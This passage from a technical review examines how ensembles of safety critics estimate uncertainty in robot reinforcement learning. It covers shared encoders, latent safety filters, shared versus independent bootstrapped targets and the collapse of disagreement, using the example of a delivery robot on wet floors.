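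As the crystals moved further from the data, the spread at first rose slightly, but more slowly than the error, then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing. This happened with all four kinds of ensemble and all three materials. A different network design also produced overconfident predictions and, in some cases, a spread that levelled off. Kurniawan and colleagues suspected that the units of their networks had reached their maximum outputs and stopped responding. This explanation fitted the most compressed graphene, but the units had also reached their limits near the natural size, so the cause remains uncertain.

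The spread between members' predictions sometimes grows far from the training data. In *Quantifying uncertainty in machine learning on nuclear binding energy* (2025), networks with different starting weights predicted the energies that hold atomic nuclei together. The spread was relatively small for one ytterbium nucleus that was eight nuclei away from the nearest training example. It increased significantly for nuclei much further from the data, where some networks produced extreme predictions. Using the spread as a warning would therefore have caught very unfamiliar nuclei but missed moderately unfamiliar ones.

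Other ensembles did disagree on unfamiliar inputs. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) tested ensembles of classifiers on tabular data. Disagreement was consistently higher where data were sparse, and it rose as the inputs changed gradually from real examples to noise. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that separately trained networks disagreed substantially about handwritten digits, including in tests with altered and wholly unfamiliar images. Members of BatchEnsemble, a design that saves resources by having members share most of their weights, hardly disagreed.

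In these experiments, spread rose away from the data in only some cases. The carbon and nuclear results are the closest to a cost critic's task because they concern numerical predictions, and in both the spread was too small or only slightly raised over part of the range where a warning was needed.

### How plain ensembles compare with other methods

Despite these failures, plain ensembles have a strong record against other ways of estimating uncertainty. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls them the de facto gold standard. In the 2019 and 2020 benchmarks it cites, ensembles consistently beat approximate Bayesian methods, which estimate a range of plausible weights. The ensembles were more accurate, better calibrated (their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right) and better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The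 review adds that their advantage narrows once the individual members are well calibrated.

Much of this record comes from tests that change the inputs. Khan and Šiljak note that the two standard tests of uncertainty under changed conditions either corrupt images or move to a new city, season or type of text. Ensembles do comparatively well on both, although their uncertainty estimates get worse as the change grows. Neither test changes the rule that connects inputs to outcomes, as happens when a slippery floor looks like a dry one.

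Which method ranks best also depends on the test. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compared fourteen methods, including plain ensembles, on images that many people had labelled. It ranked the methods by how well each detected out-of-distribution images, then by how well each identified its own regret, which is the amount by which a prediction's error exceeds that of the best possible predictor. On a standard set of small photographs, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the out-of-distribution images were similar to the training images and 0.04 when they were very different. On a set of faces, the correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47.

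The two tasks differ because an ideal detector's output depends only on how common an input is in familiar and unfamiliar data, while regret depends on the correct prediction. Neither the detector nor the spread in the kernel formula uses the labels. Success at detecting unfamiliar images is therefore weak evidence that a robot's safety margin is wide enough.

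## What changes when members share features?

Five separate critics need about five times the memory and computation of one. This increase matters most for critics that take camera images as input, because most of their weights turn pixels into features, the internal numbers from which the last layers compute a prediction. Designers can avoid most of the increase by sharing one set of features among all members. But if those features omit something, such as water on a floor, every member misses it.

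### Four designs

In a multi-head ensemble, all members share a trunk, which is every layer of the network except the last one or last few. Each member has its own small head, which turns the trunk's features into a prediction.

A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network shares its middle layers and has separate input and output weights for each member. It makes M predictions from M copies of the input fed in side by side, and the members can take different paths through the shared layers. *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Luu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which such networks could not easily fit more than two members.

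A batch ensemble has one shared weight matrix W in every layer, plus two vectors, r_m and s_m, for each member m. The member's own weights are

W_m = W ∘ (r_m s_mᵀ)

where ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. The matrix r_m s_mᵀ has rank one, which means that its entry in row i and column j is just the ith number in r_m times the jth number in s_m. A member can therefore strengthen, weaken or reverse each of the layer's inputs and outputs, but it cannot change one connection independently of the rest. In a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, W has 65,536 weights and each member adds only 512. Five members need 68,096 weights, whereas five separate layers would need 327,680.

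Critics can also share a world model, a network that predicts what the robot will observe next. Its encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers called the latent, and the critics take the latent as input instead of the image. Engineers often train the world model first and leave it unchanged while they train the critics.

### The same features give the same prediction

Write φ(s) for the shared features of state s and h_m for the head of member m. Each prediction is then

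Q_m(s, a) = h_m(φ(s), a)

If the shared features φ are the same for a wet floor and a dry one, each head gives the same output for both. The ensemble's mean and spread are therefore the same on the wet floor as on the dry one, where training has made the members agree. Adding heads or starting them from different weights cannot change this.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proves the same limit for any safety filter that reads only the latent and the proposed action. Under this result, no encoder can recover water that is missing from the camera image, but a second encoder reading the same image may preserve water that the first one drops.

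In practice, features are seldom exactly equal, and a small difference may produce only a small spread. The simplest case is a linear head, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so that Q_m = w_m · φ. A member's distance from the mean prediction is (w_m − w̄) · φ, where w̄ is the average of the heads' weights. Squaring this and averaging over the members gives

variance of the predictions = φᵀ Σ φ

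where Σ is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights. The spread, its square root, is large only if the new state has a strong feature whose weights differ between heads.

Suppose the robot's trunk has two features. One is always 1, and the other, g, measures glare from water and is 0 on dry floors. After training, the heads' weights for the constant feature have a standard deviation of 0.01. Their weights for glare have never affected a prediction, so they still have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two sets of weights are uncorrelated, the spread of the heads' predictions is √(0.0001 + 0.04g²). This is 0.01 on a dry floor and 0.10 on a wet floor where g is 0.5. If the trunk registers the glare only faintly, with a g of 0.05, the spread is 0.014. If the mean prediction is 0.02 and the robot's cautious estimate is the mean plus two spreads, that estimate is 0.22 when g is 0.5 but 0.048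 when g is 0.05, just under a limit of 0.05.

Training on dry floors doesn't push the shared trunk to make g large, and if the trunk omits the glare, every member is affected. Separate networks may all omit it too, but each has its own features, and there will be some disagreement if even one network registers the glare.

### What an encoder can leave out

Mootz and colleagues measured such an omission in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball towards a goal. A block sits at a random position and is visible only in the camera images. The researchers created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action caused a collision in one scene and was safe in the other.

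The world model's encoder learned to support predictions of the next latent, without safety labels. Although the block appeared in the encoder's input, the latents of the two scenes in a pair were almost identical, typically about 1/80,000 as far apart as those of scenes from different pairs. A filter that used this latent separated none of the pairs, refusing the action in both scenes 484 times and accepting it in both 116 times. Adding safety labels to the world model's training raised the share of separated pairs to only 10%, while a separate encoder trained on safety labels alone reached 86%.

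The researchers set every filter's threshold to accept about 2% of all hazardous actions, and every filter did. But the filter on the world model's latent accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused, compared with 3% for the filter with its own encoder. A low average miss rate therefore did not guarantee a low miss rate on the one hazard that the latent omitted. The filter on the latent also refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for the filter with its own encoder. When the planner used the filter on the latent, the ball reached 39% of the reachable goals, compared with 72% with the separate encoder.

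Each filter had a single classifier, but an ensemble of classifiers on the same latent would have the same limit. The separate encoder is less certain to help the delivery robot. In the maze, the training data included collisions with the block, so training on the labels favored an encoder that represented the block. The robot's data include no accidents on wet floors, so training on the labels would not favor representing water in a second encoder any more than it did in the first.

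Sharing can also make the spread too small in ordinary use. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) studied a four-legged robot's world model whose five members were heads on one trunk, with 89% of each member's parameters shared by all five. Over 100 predicted steps on held-out recordings, the true value fell within one spread of the prediction 42% of the time, compared with 68% for well-calibrated normal predictions. With three independently trained networks, this rose from 42% to 48%, and the ratio of error to spread fell by a factor of 1.8. But these networks had more parameters in total, and Singh's test with matched capacity was too small to confirm the gain.

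The published version of this model shares even more, because all five heads continue each simulated run from their mean prediction. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose from 4.6% to 33%. The published model's spread still had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its errors, so it was still useful for finding the least reliable predictions.

### Do the cheaper ensembles work?

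Ghasemipour and colleagues compared separate networks to the multi-head, MIMO and batch designs in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings. They used reward critics, and the agent maximized the mean of the members' estimates minus a multiple of their spread. The table gives each design's training speed relative to a single network.

| Design | 4 members | 64 members |
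|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Batch ensemble | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| MIMO | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Multi-head | 0.92 | 0.88 |

A batch ensemble saves more memory than time, because improving the policy still requires a separate calculation for each member. Four separate networks were not much slower than a batch ensemble of four, but these critics had only 256 units in each hidden layer. The savings matter more with 64 members or with large image encoders.

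On simulated running and hopping tasks, the researchers tested the more efficient designs with four members, and the batch ensemble did best among them. These tasks are not a demanding test of an ensemble, since increasing the number of separate networks from 4 to 64 made no noticeable difference. The recordings cover a narrow range of behaviour, so an agent can do well by staying close to them.

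The other tasks were mazes in which a simulated four-legged "ant" has to reach a distant corner. In the recordings, it runs along arbitrary paths, and the only reward comes near the goal. The agent has to combine pieces of different paths into a route that may not appear in any single recording, so it has to estimate which combinations the data support. On the two large-maze datasets, 64 separate networks scored about 73 and 71 out of 100, compared with 47 and 58 for four. All the designs that use less compute were unreliable, at both 4 and 64 members, and failed with most of the settings tried. The evidence on these designs is weaker, because they had two training runs per setting while the separate networks had five.

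Nguyen and colleagues report much better results for a design that, despite its name, changes the weights in the same way as a batch ensemble. They tested it on three simulated running and hopping tasks, with five sets of recordings each. It scored 83.6 on average and took 17.8 seconds per round of training. The next best method, which uses separate networks, scored 74.4 and took 103 seconds. However, that method also does other time-consuming work, such as sampling unfamiliar actions, so sharing weights accounts for only part of the difference in speed.

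The two sets of results are compatible because Nguyen and colleagues did not test the mazes. They used the tasks on which Ghasemipour and colleagues found batch ensembles competitive and extra members unnecessary. Nguyen and colleagues also tested uncertainty directly, but on a much simpler problem. They trained the network on a wavy curve between −7 and 7, then showed that disagreement grew as the input moved towards −10 and 10.

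The number of members also strongly affected the results of their method. On one set of walking recordings, the score was 93 with five members, 113 with ten, 23 with fifteen and 0.4 with twenty. Every member learns from the lowest of the members' estimates, so adding members makes the ensemble more pessimistic. With twenty members, the average estimated value fell to about minus two trillion. The researchers searched for a suitable number between two and twenty.

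Nguyen and colleagues start the members' vectors with random plus and minus signs to make the members differ. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports that starting the vectors at right angles to one another and training them to stay that way brought no improvement over random signs. But random signs do not ensure lasting diversity. In the handwritten-digit tests of *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, members hardly disagreed even on unfamiliar images, and their weights pointed in almost the same direction.

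### Stronger members, weaker ensembles

Sharing features can improve an ensemble's individual members, which sometimes perform worse than an agent trained alone. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles of ten agents, each with its own policy and critic. The agents took turns acting, one per run, and all learned from the combined experience. In most of the 55 Atari games and three of the four simulated movement tasks, the individual agents performed worse than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data.

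The researchers traced this to how little of the data each agent had produced itself. In a separate experiment, they trained pairs of agents on the same data, with one agent choosing the actions in 90% of the runs and the other in 10%. The agent that acted less did much worse. An agent learns the consequences of its choices mainly by making them, and data from agents that behave differently is a poor substitute.

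In the four games tested, letting members share more layers improved the individual agents but also made them vote more alike, so majority voting helped less. Across all 55 games, agents that shared three layers were individually better than fully separate ones, but their majority vote was no better. Lin and colleagues suggest that sharing helps partly because the shared layers have to support several agents' value estimates at once, which produces more useful features.

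Agents can get a similar benefit without sharing features. In one method, each agent kept its own network but also learned to predict the other agents' value estimates, using extra outputs that played no part in choosing actions. With ten agents playing Atari games, this increased the number of parameters by at most 5%. On a simulated humanoid, it reduced the individual agents' shortfall from about 3,000 points to about 500. The combined policies also improved, outperforming both single agents and ordinary ensembles.

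Most ensembles of safety critics evaluate only one policy, and Lin and colleagues state that their analysis does not apply to such ensembles. Their results therefore do not show that diversity makes safety critics less accurate, but they do show that better individual members are not enough to justify a shared trunk, because the members may also disagree less.

### Uncertainty in a latent space

A robot that already has a large world model may have to share its encoder, because training several world models would be expensive. UNISafe, which Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy present in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, adds a small ensemble to a single world model. Each member reads the current latent and a proposed action, then predicts a bell-shaped distribution for the next latent. The disagreement is

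u = entropy of the members' averaged distribution − average entropy of their separate distributions

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If the outcome depends on chance and every member predicts the same broad distribution, u is zero. If the members predict narrow distributions in different places, u is large. UNISafe treats any transition with u above a threshold as a failure, like a collision, and trains a fallback policy to avoid both.

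Seo and colleagues set the threshold using held-out recordings. In most of the experiments, they chose it so that, with 95% probability, a new run from the same source would have at most 5% of its steps above the threshold. This limits false alarms on familiar runs but does not guarantee that the filter will catch any particular share of unfamiliar situations.

In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. The arm failed in 41% of runs with no filter, 30% with a filter that ignored uncertainty and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe's added caution left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1% for the filter that ignored uncertainty. When the researchers replaced u with the plain variance of the members' mean predictions, the failure rate fell to 18%, but the share of unfinished runs rose to 28%. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World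 Models* (2026) adopts the same idea of counting uncertainty against an action's safety.

A world model can also lose information when it predicts the future. In one example, the model simulated a car driving into a region missing from its training data, then placed the car somewhere familiar and safe. In a related test, a filter that checked only whether the predicted latent was familiar detected 56% of unsafe states. UNISafe, which checks the combination of latent and action before the prediction, detected 95%.

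This does not protect against errors in the encoder, because every member still uses the encoder's output. Seo and colleagues assume that the robot starts in a familiar situation and that no visual distractions appear. They tried training an ensemble of world models, but the members had to predict latents that kept changing during training, and the resulting features were weaker and the uncertainty estimates less reliable.

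As a safeguard, the robot stops if even the fallback action has a u above the threshold. In a demonstration with the block-stacking game Jenga, the robot continued after a modest change in a block's colour and stopped when the images differed greatly from its training data. The safeguard works when unfamiliar images produce latents unlike those seen in training. If the encoder maps a wet floor to the same latent as a dry one, u stays low and the robot keeps moving.

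In *When World Models Lie* (2026), Cao and Bansal instead use a filter that compares, at each step, the latent that the world model predicted with the latent that the encoder computes from the new observation. The filter becomes more cautious as the gap grows. This could help the delivery robot even if its encoder ignores water. Once the robot starts to slide, its speed and position will differ from the prediction, and the gap will grow if the latent includes them. But the warning comes only after the robot has reached the wet floor, when it may no longer have room to stop.

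An encoder can also learn to register a hazard from extra information during training. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy measure how much information an observation contains about safety violations. Where it contains too little, they train the world model with additional types of sensor data. Engineers could do the same for the delivery robot by recording wheel slip alongside the camera images, but the training data would have to include some slippery floors.

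## What happens when members learn from a common target?

Critics that share no weights can still become similar if they train on the same targets. Each bootstrapped target includes an estimate for the next state, and the designer chooses which estimate to use. If each member uses its own, disagreement about the next state spreads back to earlier states, just as costs do. If all members use one combined estimate, training pushes them to agree on every recorded transition, even where they disagreed widely about the next state.

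### Whose estimate goes into the target?

With independent targets, member m learns from its own target network:

y_m = c + γ Q_m(s′, a′)

Wu and colleagues train their cost critics on a shared target, so every member learns from the same number. Methods differ in how they calculate this number, and the simplest choice is the mean of the members' estimates.

Ghasemipour and colleagues found that a shared pessimistic target was the most common choice in the work they reviewed. For reward critics, this target is the lowest of the members' estimates, or their mean minus a multiple of their spread. An and colleagues' SAC-N, for example, trains all N critics towards the lowest of N estimates. For a cautious cost critic, the target must instead be the highest estimate or an upper confidence bound.

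Some methods combine only a few members at a time. REDQ, a method for reward critics, takes the minimum over a random subset of the ensemble. Kwon and colleagues apply the idea to costs, using the higher of two estimates drawn at random from four critics. The subset changes between updates, but every member still learns from the same target in each update.

Another group of methods pools quantiles. Each critic predicts several quantiles of the distribution of possible outcomes instead of only the average. Truncated quantile critics (TQC) pool all the members' quantiles, drop the most optimistic ones and train every member towards the rest. Li and colleagues also use pooled quantile critics. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses the TQC rule for one set of critics in its safety policy, but updates a second set separately. *Multi-Actor Multi-Critic Deep Deterministic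 Reinforcement Learning with a Novel Q-Ensemble Method* (2025) instead bases its shared target on a chosen quantile of the critics' individual estimates.

Designers can also combine individual and shared targets. In one family of tests, *Robust-Ensemble Soft Actor-Critic (RE-SAC)* (Zhang, Zheng and Zhang, 2026) gave each reward critic a target that weighted its own estimate at 75% and the ensemble's minimum at 25%.

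### One step back

Suppose the robot recorded a harmless step along a dry corridor. In the next state, its current policy would swerve at full speed, which the robot never did in the recordings. Five critics estimate the collision risk after that swerve at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 percentage points. The recorded step has a cost of 0, and γ is 0.9 to keep the arithmetic simple. The table shows the targets for the recorded step, with the spread computed using divisor M.

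| Target rule | Members' targets | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.8, 3.6, 5.4, 7.2, 9.0 | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Shared mean | 5.4 for all | 5.4 | 0 |
| Shared mean + 1 spread | 7.9 for all | 7.9 | 0 |
| Shared maximum | 9.0 for all | 9.0 | 0 |
| Maximum of two random members | between 3.6 and 9.0, same for all | 7.2 on average | 0 |
| 75% own, 25% maximum | 3.6, 5.0, 6.3, 7.7, 9.0 | 6.3 | 1.9 |

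Critics that learn from a shared target have no spread, but a pessimistic target still makes their estimates cautious. If the robot uses the mean plus one spread as its cautious estimate, independent targets give 5.4 + 2.5 = 7.9, the same as the shared upper bound. But a risk of 7.9 points with no spread looks like a well-documented risk. Without spread, a disagreement alarm will not go off, and the designer cannot choose a larger multiple of the spread without retraining the critics. If the shared target is the mean instead, the estimates lose the caution as well as the spread.

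These figures assume that the critics fit their targets exactly. In practice they do not, so some disagreement remains, but it comes from incomplete training rather than from the members' earlier estimates for the swerve.

Osband and colleagues prove a closely related result. Suppose the value of the next state is uncertain and follows a bell-shaped distribution Y, with mean μ_Y and variance σ_Y². A designer fits another bell-shaped distribution X, with mean μ and variance σ², to the state before it by minimizing the expected squared difference between independent draws:

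E[(X − Y)²] = (μ − μ_Y)² + σ² + σ_Y²

The minimum is at μ = μ_Y and σ = 0, so the earlier state's value appears to have no uncertainty. But if that state always leads to the next state with no immediate cost, its value (ignoring discounting) is exactly as uncertain as the next state's.

Osband and colleagues aimed this lemma at variational inference, a family of methods that fit a distribution over a network's weights. It also applies to shared targets, because a member that departs from the common target only increases its training error. Independent targets avoid the problem by pairing each member's prediction with its own estimate of the next state. Each member can then have zero error while the predictions keep their full spread. Chenreddy and Delage (2026) warn in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* of the same collapse when a whole distribution of value estimates learns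 from one pessimistic target. Without extra regularization, a single point estimate can be an optimal solution. They suggest stopping training early or adding terms that keep the distribution wide or close to a prior.

Carrying the members' disagreement back to earlier states matters because a robot needs the warning before it reaches the dangerous state. Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties*, illustrate this with a chain of states in which the recorded agent always took the same action. They trained 128 value functions to evaluate policies that sometimes take an untried action. The members disagreed most near the start of the chain, where a policy still had many chances to take the untried action, and little near the end.

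They also tested whether such warnings improve decisions. In a simulated grid world, an agent had to open a door of a given colour, using recordings from an expert that always failed at certain tasks, such as opening doors on the north wall. Before starting, the agent could reject the tasks it was most uncertain about. On the largest grid, it scored 3.4 when it rejected tasks at random, 4.6 with three ensemble members, 6.1 with fifteen and 6.5 with thirty-five. It scored 2.3 when it measured only how unfamiliar the first state and action were. The starting situations were mostly familiar, and the gaps in the data came later in the tasks. The ensemble members also had randomized prior functions, and the test included no shared-target ensemble, so it does not isolate the effect of the target rule.

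### Many steps back

Over many steps, predictions for one transition also affect predictions for others. Ghasemipour and colleagues work out the result for very wide networks that evaluate a fixed policy and fully fit their targets in each training round.

Let X be the recorded state-action pairs and X′ the next states, each paired with the action the policy would take there. The matrix C from the one-step kernel formula now has a row for each pair in X′ and a column for each pair in X. Each entry is the change in the prediction for a next pair when the target for a recorded pair rises by 1. Let δ = Q₀(X′) − C Q₀(X), which is the part of a member's predictions that comes from its random starting weights. One round of training with independent targets gives

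new Q(X′) = δ + C(c + γ × old Q(X′))

where c is now the list of recorded costs. Repeating the round multiplies earlier contributions by γC each time, which builds up the sum

B = I + γC + γ²C² + …

where I is the identity matrix. The theorem assumes that γC is small enough for this sum to converge. It gives a lower bound on reward, the mean minus one spread. For costs, the same derivation gives an upper bound:

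independent targets: B C c + √E[(Bδ)²]

shared upper bound as target: B C c + B √E[δ²]

The squares and roots apply to each entry separately, and E averages over random starting weights. B C c is the estimate with no added caution, which is the same for both rules, and the rest is the safety margin. The rule with independent targets passes each member's deviation back through B and calculates the spread at the end. The rule with a shared upper bound calculates the spread after a single step, then passes it back through B as if it were a real cost.

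If the members instead learn from their shared mean, and the designer adds the spread only at the end, the same steps give B C c + √E[δ²]. The mean prediction again matches the one from independent targets, but the margin contains only one step of uncertainty, so it would be no wider even if every path from that state led to unrecorded states.

Zanger and colleagues extend the analysis of independent targets to critics that update their targets continuously during training. For any input x, such a critic converges to

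Q(x) = Q₀(x) + Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) − γΘ(X′, X)]⁻¹ (c + γQ₀(X′) − Q₀(X))

Independent targets make the spread depend on where the policy leads but, as in the one-step formula, not on the recorded costs.

### How a safety margin can become negative

The margin can be negative with a shared upper bound, because C can contain negative numbers, but not with independent targets, where the margin is a standard deviation.

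Negative entries arise easily when a model extrapolates. Suppose a critic fits a straight line to target costs y₁ and y₂ at speeds of 1 and 2 metres per second. Its predicted cost at 3 metres per second is then 2y₂ − y₁, so raising the target at 1 metre per second, perhaps out of caution, lowers the prediction at 3.

In an example with two transitions, the rows of C are (0, −1) and (0, 0). Raising the target for transition 2 by 1 lowers the prediction for the state after transition 1 by 1, and the targets have no other effect on the next-state predictions. The one-step spreads for the two next states are 1 and 2, and γ is 0.9. A shared upper bound therefore raises the target for transition 2 by 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which lowers the prediction for the state after transition 1 by 1.8. That state's own margin adds back only 1. The net change is 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so the estimate meant to be cautious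 is lower than the one with no caution added.

With independent targets, the margin is the standard deviation of δ₁ − 0.9δ₂. It is 2.1 if the two deviations are uncorrelated, and between 0.8 and 2.8 for any correlation. The next table also includes the case where the −1 in C is changed to +1.

| Target rule | Margin with −1 | Margin with +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uncorrelated deviations | 2.1 | 2.1 |
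| Shared mean, spread added at the end | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shared upper bound | −0.8 | 2.8 |

When B has no negative entries, a shared upper bound is always at least as cautious as independent targets. The standard deviation of a sum is never larger than the sum of the standard deviations, so adding up standard deviations along a path ignores the chance that deviations partly cancel. A shared upper bound can thus be too cautious or not cautious enough, depending on how the network generalizes.

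A nonnegative margin keeps the cautious estimate at or above the ensemble's mean. It does not guarantee that the estimate exceeds the true cost, because independent targets also feed the members' shared errors back into training.

### Simulations and benchmark tests

Ghasemipour and colleagues checked how easily the margin's sign reverses in 1,000 simulations with linear critics. Each simulation had 25 transitions, with states and actions of 30 random numbers each and a γ of 0.5. After they removed runs in which training could diverge, 221 runs had a margin of the wrong sign for at least one next state. The data were pure noise, with fewer transitions than inputs to the critic, so the problem can arise without an elaborate construction, but the count is not an estimate of how often it occurs in real critics.

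The shared targets looked reasonable in a simpler test, in which an agent moved steadily to the right along a line and the researchers removed all data from the middle third. When 64 small networks were trained on independent targets, their predictions differed to the left of the gap, where the agent still had to cross it, and were similar to the right. Targets based on the shared minimum or shared lower bound produced lower bounds close to those of the independent ensemble.

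This test also revealed a weakness in the theory. The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks, but as the researchers widened theirs, the useful pattern of disagreement disappeared and the spread became very small. They suspect this happened because such networks do not learn features from the data. Scaling the weights in a way that allows feature learning preserved the pattern even in the widest networks. The theorem therefore explains how the sign can reverse, but its predicted spreads are a poor guide to those of practical networks.

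Their benchmark tests compared the rules in offline reinforcement learning, using programs that differed in only two lines of code. On twelve sets of recordings of simulated running, hopping and walking, four critics with a shared lower bound did worse than a single critic. With four critics, a shared minimum did as well as independent targets. With 64, the shared minimum's performance dropped significantly on 7 of the 12 sets, while that of independent targets did not change.

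On the ant mazes, both kinds of shared target failed completely, with 4 critics and with 64. The scores for independent targets, out of about 100, were:

| Maze and recordings | 4 critics | 64 critics |
|---|---|---|
| Small, standard | 98.6 | 97.8 |
| Small, diverse | 76.6 | 81.8 |
| Medium, play | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 83.0 | 88.6 |
| Large, play | 46.8 | 72.6 |
| Large, diverse | 58.2 | 71.4 |

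The best earlier method in the comparison, implicit Q-learning (IQL), scored about 70 on the medium mazes and 40 to 48 on the large ones. The table uses the best settings found for each task, with five training runs per setting. The shared-target tests had two runs per setting, but it is still hard to attribute a complete failure to bad luck.

The scores do not show which way the shared targets failed. *Towards Robust Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Uncertainty and Smoothness* (2023) attributes the failure on the ant mazes to too much pessimism, which stops the agent from trying unfamiliar combinations of paths. It therefore uses independent targets on the mazes and shared targets for running and walking. The theorem predicts excess pessimism when B is mostly positive. For a cost critic, too large a margin leaves the delivery robot standing in the corridor, while a negative margin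 makes it more willing to take an action because the critics disagree about what follows.

### Why designers still share targets

Shared pessimistic targets often work well. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) collects published scores for nine sets of running, hopping and walking recordings. SAC-N, which uses the shared minimum, averages 83.5, compared with 81.6 for IQL. EDAC, which adds a term that makes the critics differ, averages 92.9. Ghasemipour and colleagues also found a small shared-minimum ensemble competitive on these kinds of task. The comparison does not include the mazes.

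Sharing also makes each member's target less noisy. *UACER* (2025), which trains an agent against an adversary, gives every critic the same target "to reduce the variance in the Q-function estimate". Averaging reduces the noise only slightly when the members' errors are strongly correlated. In the wide-network theory, the ensemble's mean prediction is the same whether members share a mean target or use independent ones. Sharing therefore benefits only the individual critics, and it puts the same remaining error into all of them. *UACER* then has to reintroduce differences between the critics by adding noise to the weights and choosing activation functions at random.

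Pessimistic sharing also counters the selection bias that makes cost critics underestimate and reward critics overestimate. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that combining estimates with different errors reduces this bias. Removing the target networks and two-critic ensembles from two strong offline methods made both perform worse. This gives practitioners good reason to keep some form of stabilization, but it does not show that the members need a common target.

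Stable targets and separate members are not mutually exclusive. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, studied critics with randomized prior functions, the fixed random networks that Osband and colleagues add to their members. If g is the random function, the trainable part of a member with an independent target learns as if the observed reward were

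r + γg(s′, a′) − g(s, a)

The terms in g are unrelated to the task, and bootstrapping spreads their noise through the value estimates. Diaz-Bone and colleagues therefore train one common network on the mean value and use a separate output for each member to propagate back its deviation from that mean. In the robot example, the common network would learn 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the members would learn deviations of −3.6, −1.8, 0, 1.8 and 3.6. Their sums are the same five targets as before, but errors in learning the deviations no longer affect the mean.

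On a task in which a cart swings up a pole, the separated version was better than ordinary training at detecting unfamiliar states. Its spread also matched the actual errors more closely, and its mean was nearer to the returns measured in simulation. The test concerned reward, but the method doesn't depend on that, so cost critics could also use it to share a stable mean without losing their disagreement.

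### Recent tests of the target rule

Zhang and colleagues compared a shared mean with a shared minimum on a simulated bus line, where an agent decides how long to hold each bus at a stop. They trained ten reward critics with each rule and kept everything else fixed. On average, the critics underestimated future reward by 673 with the minimum and overestimated it by 16 with the mean. The mean also led to higher total reward in all three training runs. Removing pessimism from a cost critic would be riskier because it would lower the predicted costs.

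Zhang and colleagues prove that the difference between the mean and the minimum depends only on how much the members disagree. A pessimistic target therefore adds the least caution where training on common targets has already made the members similar.

*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) compared two rules for combining several pairs of reward critics in a safe reinforcement learning method. Taking the minimum over all pairs made the agent too pessimistic to explore and improve, so the method takes the minimum within each pair and then averages across pairs. Upadhyay varied κ in a target equal to the mean minus κ times the spread, where a larger κ is more pessimistic. Raising κ from 0 to 1 lowered the score from 82.5 to 77.4 on one set of walking recordings and from 58.1 to 13.7 on one set of hopping recordings. Each figure comes from a single training run, but the size of the second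 drop suggests that a κ tuned on one task can be badly wrong on another.

All three comparisons are between shared target rules for reward critics. They bear on how pessimistic a common target should be, but they don't settle whether cost critics do better with a common target or with a separate target for each critic.

### What independent targets still have in common

Members with independent targets usually still learn from the same transitions. If the robot's bumper failed to register a light collision, every member's target includes a recorded cost of 0 for it. If nobody stepped out of a doorway in the recordings, every member learns that the doorway is safe. Resampling the transitions cannot add an event that the robot never recorded.

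Members usually share the next action too, because they all evaluate one policy. That policy favours actions with low predicted cost, so every target tends to use actions whose cost the ensemble underestimates. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Buffered Quantile Objectives* (2026), each critic chooses the next action using its own target network, so the critics no longer share the next action, but they also no longer evaluate the same behaviour. That suits an agent exploring for reward, but a safety critic has to predict the cost of the policy the robot will follow.

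No recorded transition leads onto a wet floor, so no member's target includes an estimate for one, whether targets are shared or independent. Independent targets preserve disagreement between members about risky manoeuvres on dry floors, and some of that disagreement may carry over to wet floors that the networks represent similarly.

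## Do members become more alike during training, and how can one tell?

Training is meant to reduce some disagreement among the critics. As the robot records more runs on dry floors, its five critics should come to agree about dry floors, because the data determine the answer there. This is justified convergence, whereas collapse is the loss of disagreement about states for which the critics have no data, such as wet floors. A designer who tracks the spread only on familiar states can't tell justified convergence from collapse, because the spread there falls in both cases.

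### Agreement without evidence

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) constructs a problem in which agreement is certainly unjustified. In terms of the robot, suppose wet tiles carry a 90% collision risk in half of all buildings and a 10% risk in the other half, and the two kinds of building can't be told apart from dry-floor data. Critics trained on many simulated buildings of both kinds learn to predict 50% for wet tiles, the best single prediction.

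Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on an abstract version of this problem, in which the true risk was either 10% or 90% and the networks could not tell which. Their disagreement fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, on a scale where complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome is 0.69. The uncertainty that came from not knowing which risk applied stayed at 0.368 throughout. Predicting 50% was reasonable, but the networks' agreement hid this remaining uncertainty.

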